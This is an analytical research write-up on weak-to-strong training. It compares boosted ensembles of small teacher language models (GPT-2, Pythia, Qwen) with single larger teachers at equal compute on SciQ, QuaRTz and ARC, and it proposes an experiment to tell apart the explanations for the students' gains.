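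This supports one idea behind boosting, that a less accurate teacher can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. But AdaBoost raises the weight of every example a teacher gets wrong, including those where the student would have corrected the error anyway. Some rounds may therefore improve the teachers but not the student.

Choosing teachers by how far the student surpasses them would also be a mistake. Li and Cai show that some single teacher always gives the largest gain, but its student can be far worse than one trained on the best combination of teachers. A teacher can give a large gain just because it makes large errors that the student easily removes.

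Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data. In one, they ranked teachers by accuracy and by value to the student, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions but only 0.34 when they had more structure. Fine-tuned copies of one language model probably make structured errors, but Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy is such a poor guide to a teacher's value in practice.

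Other experiments tested how many correct labels are needed to find good vote weights. With 2, 4 and 8 unknown quantities, imperfect weights added an average error of 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times σ²/n, where n is the number of correct labels and σ² is the noise in them. Five teachers leave at most four unknowns, and with four, 100 correct labels would reduce the extra error to about 0.04σ². The experiments also measured how many labels it took to decide, for every candidate teacher at once, whether the student would beat its labels. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown, this took 100 to 110 labels, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When the decisions were independent, the number of labels rose from 175 to 749 over the same range. These results confirm the formulas under the theory's own assumptions.

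The formula for the gain changes if regularisation or early stopping pulls the student's predictions towards zero. Suppose the true value is 1 and the student predicts half of whatever label it is trained on. Trained on the true label, it predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. Trained on a teacher's label of 2, it predicts 1 and has no error. A student trained on a teacher's labels can therefore beat the oracle, the student trained on true labels, if the teacher's error happens to offset this shrinkage.

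### Explaining the boosted students' gains

Ten rounds of boosting raised the accuracy of GPT-2 teachers on SciQ by about a point, while the average boosted Qwen student gained 6.5 points. On the random split of QuaRTz, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia teachers gained 0.1 points and their 1.4-billion-parameter student gained 2.8. Removing random errors alone can't easily explain this, since it would improve the teachers' labels at least as directly as it would improve the student. The results fit the idea that boosting replaced systematic errors with more varied ones, which the students could average out.

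The differences between students also fit Li and Cai's view that a label's value depends on which student learns from it. On hard SciQ questions, boosting GPT-2 Medium teachers helped Qwen students most, GPT-2 Large students less and GPT-2 XL students not at all. This is weak support, because their theory allows the student's error to lie almost anywhere in a wide range and so would fit many other results too.

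Agrawal and colleagues chose the best student round, which inflates the students' gain but not the teachers' and may explain part of the pattern. For GPT-2 and Qwen, this choice accounts for about two points of the gain at that round, but none of the 6.5-point average. A baseline run that scored low by chance could explain some of that average, but if baseline runs vary as much as the boosted ones did, this one would have to be more than four standard deviations below the mean.

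The confidence of the labels could also matter. Xu and colleagues moved labels towards 50% without changing which answer was more likely. Students trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly became less accurate, while those trained with a reversed version of the loss did well even when the labels were almost exactly 50%. A student's accuracy can therefore change while the accuracy of its labels stays constant. Averaging several teachers often produces softer probabilities, but Agrawal and colleagues trained the SciQ students on the vote's final yes or no, so softer labels can't explain those gains. If the baseline students received probabilities, as in the original OpenAI experiment, the boosted students had harder labels, and this difference alone could have affected the result.

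### An experiment to separate the explanations

The GPT-2 and Qwen pair would be a good choice for a direct test, because the models are small and the reported gain is large. Researchers could label the same questions in five ways and train students on each set:

- yes-or-no labels from one teacher
- the same teacher's probabilities
- yes-or-no labels from five boosted teachers
- yes-or-no labels from an equal vote of five independently trained teachers
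- the single teacher's yes-or-no labels, with randomly chosen mistakes corrected until they are as accurate as the boosted labels

Each set would need about ten runs with newly trained teachers and students, all using the same number of rounds. If scores vary by 1.4 points between runs, as they did between boosting rounds, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of two or three points.

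If students trained on the boosted teachers' labels beat those trained on the randomly corrected labels, boosting must have changed which errors remain, not only how many. A similar gain from the equal vote would mean that training several teachers is enough without the reweighting. The two single-teacher sets would show how much label confidence matters. If all five sets gave about the same result, selection or an unlucky baseline would most likely explain the published gains.

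It would also help to measure how often each student repeats its teachers' mistakes on new questions. If boosting works by making errors more varied, the student trained on boosted labels should repeat them less often than the student trained on randomly corrected labels, even though both sets of labels contain the same number of errors.

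## Several small teachers against one larger teacher at equal compute

A boosted ensemble of five teachers takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one of its members. The same compute could train and run a single teacher about five times as large, so beating one small teacher isn't enough to justify the ensemble. Agrawal and colleagues use a single teacher the size of one ensemble member as their baseline and never compare the ensemble with a larger teacher that uses equal compute. Their published tables cover several teacher sizes, however, so a rough comparison is possible. In that comparison, the larger teacher usually produces a better student on SciQ and QuaRTz. The choice makes little difference on ARC, and with Qwen2.5 models the result depends on the sizes compared.

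### The cost of training and labelling

A language model needs about two operations per parameter to process one token. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses the same estimate. Training needs about six, because working out how to change the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. A teacher with N parameters therefore needs about 6N operations per token in each pass through the training data, and 2N per token it processes when labelling. T such teachers together need T times as many operations, and so does one teacher with T × N parameters.

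After each round of boosting, the new teacher has to process the training data once more to measure its weighted error, which adds about 7% to the compute for five training passes. The compute spent on discarded teachers also counts. If someone trains five teachers and an ensemble of two does best on the validation set, the total still includes all five. The comparisons below leave out both sources of extra compute, which favours boosting.

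At equal compute, boosting several small teachers can take longer than training one larger teacher, because each boosting round has to wait for the previous one. Agrawal and colleagues note in their cost analysis that training time grows in proportion to the number of teachers, although each round needs hardware for only one small model. A single larger teacher takes no more training steps than one small teacher, so it can finish before the ensemble if there is enough hardware to make each step fast.

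This compute comparison leaves out pretraining. All members of a boosted ensemble start from the same pretrained model, whereas a larger teacher needs a larger pretrained model, which takes far more compute to produce than any fine-tuning on a few thousand questions. For someone who had to do the pretraining, the ensemble might take much less compute overall. Here all the pretrained models already existed and were free to download, so the relevant compute is what fine-tuning and labelling use.

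### GPT-2 teachers on SciQ

The four sizes of GPT-2 have about 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters, which allows five fairly close matches. The table gives the accuracy of the Qwen1.5-1.8B student on the random split.

| Boosted teachers | Combined size | Student | One larger teacher | Size | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-2 | 372M | 70.2% | GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 72.2% |
| 6 GPT-2 | 744M | 73.4% | GPT-2 Large | 774M | 74.9% |
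| 2 GPT-2 Medium | 710M | 74.2% | GPT-2 Large | 774M | 74.9% |
| 4 GPT-2 Medium | 1,420M | 75.7% | GPT-2 XL | 1,558M | 73.3% |
| 2 GPT-2 Large | 1,548M | 71.7% | GPT-2 XL | 1,558M | 73.3% |

The larger teacher produced the better student in four of the five cases, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. In the fifth, the student of an ensemble of four GPT-2 Medium models scored 75.7%, 2.4 points above GPT-2 XL's student. Part of that lead is probably luck, since 75.7% is the best score among the nine boosted rounds for this pair. Their average was 74.1%, which is still 0.8 points ahead. GPT-2 XL's student may also have scored low by chance, since it finished 1.6 points below GPT-2 Large's student even though GPT-2 XL was the slightly more accurate teacher.

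Every score in the table comes from one training run. If runs vary by about 1.4 points, as the boosted GPT-2 rounds did, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so none of the five gaps is convincing by itself. But the larger teacher also did better in all four comparisons with other students. A GPT-2 XL student scored 62.8% with three GPT-2 teachers and 65.5% with one GPT-2 Medium. It scored 64.8% with six GPT-2 teachers and 65.1% with two GPT-2 Medium teachers, compared with 68.2% with one GPT-2 Large. A GPT-2 Large student scored 62.0% with three GPT-2 teachers and 62.6% with one GPT-2 Medium. In total, the larger teacher is ahead in eight of nine comparisons, although these share many of the same teachers and aren't independent.

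The larger teacher's advantage is more consistent in the teachers' own accuracy. In all five matches in the table, it was more accurate than the ensemble, by 0.3 to 5.1 points. The biggest gap was between six GPT-2 models, at 61.3%, and one GPT-2 Large, at 66.4%, but the student of GPT-2 Large led by only 1.5 points. This is the most encouraging result for boosting here, because it fits the idea that a student is less likely to copy the errors in boosted labels.

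The easy-to-hard split of SciQ can't settle the matter, because nearly all of these students score below chance on the hard questions.

### Pythia teachers on QuaRTz and ARC

The Pythia results are averages over three runs, so they allow a better comparison, but the sizes don't match as closely, and in most cases the ensemble uses more compute than the single teacher. The table covers the random splits, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model as the student. The second column gives the ensemble's compute as a multiple of the single teacher's.

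| Boosted teachers vs one teacher | Relative cost | QuaRTz, boosted | QuaRTz, one teacher | ARC, boosted | ARC, one teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 70M vs 160M | 0.9 | 51.0 ± 0.2 | 51.5 ± 0.5 | 31.4 ± 0.4 | 31.0 ± 0.2 |
| 4 × 160M vs 410M | 1.6 | 51.7 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 31.7 ± 0.4 | 31.2 ± 0.3 |
| 4 × 410M vs 1B | 1.6 | 59.0 ± 0.9 | 61.5 ± 1.4 | 31.9 ± 0.3 | 32.1 ± 0.0 |
| 2 × 1B vs 1.4B | 1.4 | 64.0 ± 0.9 | 67.9 ± 0.8 | 32.5 ± 0.1 | 32.4 ± 0.4 |

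On QuaRTz, the larger teacher produced the better student in every row, even when it used much less compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter teacher's lead over two 1-billion-parameter teachers is about three times the combined standard error. The 1-billion-parameter teacher's lead over four smaller ones is less certain, at only 1.5 times the combined standard error.

Two comparisons with the 1.4-billion-parameter student match compute more closely. The student scored 53.0% with three 160-million-parameter teachers and 56.3% with one 410-million-parameter teacher. It scored 57.7% with two 410-million-parameter teachers and 58.9% with one 1-billion-parameter teacher, a difference that could be noise. On the easy-to-hard split, the 2.8-billion-parameter student scored 2.7 to 4.2 points higher with the larger teacher in three of the four pairs. In the pair with the smallest teachers, it scored about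 50% either way.

The total compute also includes the student's. The table gives the approximate compute in billions of operations per token in each half of the data, along with the student's accuracy on the random split of QuaRTz. The compute figures assume that the teacher's and student's halves have the same number of tokens and that every model makes five passes through its half, as in these experiments.

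| Teachers | Cost of teachers | Cost of 2.8B student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 410M | 13 | 84 | 55.7% |
| One 1B | 32 | 84 | 61.5% |
| One 1.4B | 45 | 84 | 67.9% |
| Four 410M, boosted | 52 | 84 | 59.0% |

One 1.4-billion-parameter teacher uses about 15% less compute than four boosted teachers with 410 million parameters each, and its student is 8.9 points more accurate. Training the student takes the most compute in every row, so there is little reason to save compute on the teacher when a better one is available.

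On ARC, by contrast, the boosted teachers' student was ahead in three of the four pairs on the random split and all four on the easy-to-hard split, but never by more than 0.7 points. The gaps are probably small because the Pythia students' accuracy hardly depends on the quality of their ARC labels. On the random split, the 70-million-parameter teacher's labels were right about 24% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, yet its student scored 30.9%. Using a teacher twenty times as large raised the student's score by only 1.5 points, compared with 17.7 points on QuaRTz. Because ARC scores barely differ between students of the worst and best teachers, they are weak evidence about whether an ensemble is better than a larger model.

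### Qwen2.5 teachers

For the newer Qwen2.5 models, Agrawal and colleagues report student results only for the 3-billion-parameter teachers, so the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter teachers can be compared only on their own accuracy. They give a single range for the gains from boosting at both sizes. The table uses the top of that range for the smaller teachers, which probably overstates some of their scores.

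| Test | One 1.5B teacher | Boosted 1.5B teachers, at most | One 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 46.0% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| QuaRTz, random | 74.2% | 78.2% | 81.3% |
| Math-mc, random | 47.2% | 49.4% | 61.7% |
| ARC, easy-to-hard | 38.1% | 41.0% | 42.9% |
| QuaRTz, easy-to-hard | 72.8% | 74.5% | 81.0% |
| Math-mc, easy-to-hard | 45.4% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

One 3-billion-parameter teacher does better than the ensemble of smaller models on all six tests, by 0.4 to 12.3 points. It takes no more compute than the ensemble, because even two of the smaller models together have 3 billion parameters.

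Boosting does much better at the next size up. The 7-billion-parameter student trained only on the teachers' true labels can also stand in for one larger teacher. On the random splits, the boosted 3-billion-parameter teachers beat this student by 57.0% to 56.0% on ARC, 85.2% to 83.5% on QuaRTz and 64.0% to 62.9% on Math-mc.

The results on the six harder tests are less clear. As published, the ensemble is slightly ahead on ARC and high-school mathematics but behind on the other four. It trails by less than half a point on QuaRTz and elementary mathematics, by 7 points on college mathematics and by 12 on Math-mc. However, the ensemble's published Math-mc score of 37% was probably miscopied. If the true score is about 54%, the ensemble leads on Math-mc by about 5 points, and it and the larger teacher each lead on three tests.

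These two comparisons differ because the larger model's advantage isn't constant. Moving from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters raised a single teacher's accuracy on the random splits by 7 to 15 points, while moving from 3 to 7 billion raised it by only 1 to 2. Boosting added between 0.4 and 4 points, which is enough to make up for the gain from 3 to 7 billion but not the gain from 1.5 to 3 billion. Boosting may therefore be most useful when larger models have stopped improving much on a task, though poorly chosen training settings for the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the same pattern.

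It is also uncertain whether the ensemble and the 7-billion-parameter model used the same amount of compute. Agrawal and colleagues describe their combined sizes as "comparable in most cases" but don't say how many Qwen teachers they used. Two would total 6 billion parameters, three 9 billion and five 15 billion, about twice the size of the single model. A lead of one or two points could also change with another random seed.

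### Ensembles and larger networks in other research

Outside weak-to-strong training, researchers have also compared ensembles with larger networks, mostly using independently trained members with equal votes. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that splitting one wide network into several thinner ones improves performance once the total number of parameters is large enough. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports the same advantage, measured by the probability the networks assign to the right answers after a correction for overconfidence. With a fairly small number of networks, the ensemble was only moderately slower than the single wide one.

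In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that ensembles improve accuracy, but that a single larger network can match both this accuracy and the other supposed advantages of ensembles, such as better uncertainty estimates and better performance on data unlike the training data. An ensemble's accuracy on unfamiliar data depended strongly on its accuracy on ordinary data, and having several members added no further robustness. If this also holds for boosted language models, an ensemble has no special advantage on an easy-to-hard split over a larger teacher that is equally accurate on easy questions.

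The best evidence in favour of ensembles of language models comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They asked how to get the best model from a limited amount of text when compute is plentiful. They trained models from scratch on 200 million tokens and measured their loss on new text, which is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. With ordinary settings, larger models eventually started to overfit. With much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, the loss kept falling as models grew and approximately followed this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

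loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

According to the formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43. Three 300-million-parameter models did better than that when their logits were averaged, while a single model with the same total of 900 million parameters would have a loss of about 3.49. As more 300-million-parameter models are added, the ensemble's loss approaches an estimated 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for a large ensemble. Those settings use more passes through the data and less weight decay, so each member overfits more. Because a good ensemble member is not necessarily the best model on its own, tuning each weak teacher separately may not produce the best ensemble.

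This result seems to conflict with the QuaRTz comparison, where larger teachers did better. An important difference is how much the larger model has learned at the start. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, every model began with random parameters and learned from the same 200 million tokens. A weak teacher has already been trained on a huge amount of text, and a larger pretrained model has usually learned more from it. Fine-tuning several copies of a small model on the same labelled questions can't supply the knowledge it lacks. The copies also share one starting point, so they probably differ less than models trained from scratch.

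Copies of a pretrained model can still make a useful ensemble. Kim and colleagues also continued training pretrained models on mathematical text, and an ensemble that made repeated passes through 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on 73 billion. This shows that an ensemble can make better use of limited data, but the comparison was with training on more data, not with a larger model. An equal-compute test with teachers pretrained separately from different random seeds would show whether the shared starting point limits boosted teachers.

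In the same work, Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. Compressing an ensemble of teachers in this way before labelling could reduce the compute that labelling takes. In the Pythia experiments this would save little, because labelling accounts for about a sixteenth of the teachers' compute. It would save more with millions of unlabelled questions and only a few thousand labelled ones.

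### Many samples from a cheaper model

Bansal and colleagues studied a related choice between using a fixed amount of labelling compute to generate a few solutions from a large model or more from a small one. If all solutions are the same length, the number a model can generate is inversely proportional to its size, so they compared three solutions per problem from Gemma2-9B with one from Gemma2-27B, and then 30 from the smaller model with 10 from the larger. They kept only solutions that reached the correct final answer and fine-tuned models on them.

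On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller model solved 11% more problems at the lower budget and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. More of its solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, but models trained on its data still did better than models trained on the larger model's data. Even the 27-billion-parameter model improved more from training on the smaller model's solutions than on its own.

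The result doesn't show that several weak teachers beat one strong one, because all the samples come from a single small model and the budget covers only generating solutions, not training a series of teachers. The filter also uses true answers, which makes a large difference. Suppose the small model solves a problem 40% of the time, the large one 60%, and attempts are independent. At least one of three small-model attempts is right 78.4% of the time, and the filter keeps it. Without true answers, someone has to choose among the attempts, and a majority of the three are right only 35.2% of the time.

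Weak-to-strong training is for questions whose answers nobody has, so it can't use this filter. The finding is more relevant to tasks where solutions are hard to produce but easy to check, such as programs with reliable tests. For those tasks, sampling one small teacher many times may be a better use of compute than boosting or a larger teacher.

### When no larger supervisor is available

All these comparisons assume that a larger teacher is an option. In the future situation that the experiments imitate, more capable systems may exist, but using one as the teacher would mean relying on the kind of system that needs supervision. If more compute can't produce a better supervisor that people can trust, an ensemble could be worthwhile even if it uses a lot of compute.

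This is a good argument for studying ensembles, and it makes the baseline of one teacher of the same size more reasonable. It also makes some experiments more relevant than others, because the ensemble should consist of the most capable models that people trust, and there would be no reason to boost much smaller ones. The closest Pythia experiment pairs a 1.4-billion-parameter teacher with a 2.8-billion-parameter student. Boosting raised that student's accuracy by half a point to one point on the four tests.

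When a larger teacher is ruled out, the compute could also go toward training independent teachers of the same size or tuning one teacher more carefully. Boosting would need to beat these options with the same compute, and the equal-vote comparison with Qwen teachers doesn't show that it does.

With human supervisors, the main constraint is their time. Having five experts answer every question takes five times as many hours as having one answer it, and those hours could instead go into labelling more questions or checking each answer more carefully. Nobody can retrain a person from scratch on reweighted examples, so the nearest human equivalent of boosting would be to recruit each new expert for the kinds of questions that the previous ones got wrong. This requires knowing the correct answers to at least some of those questions.
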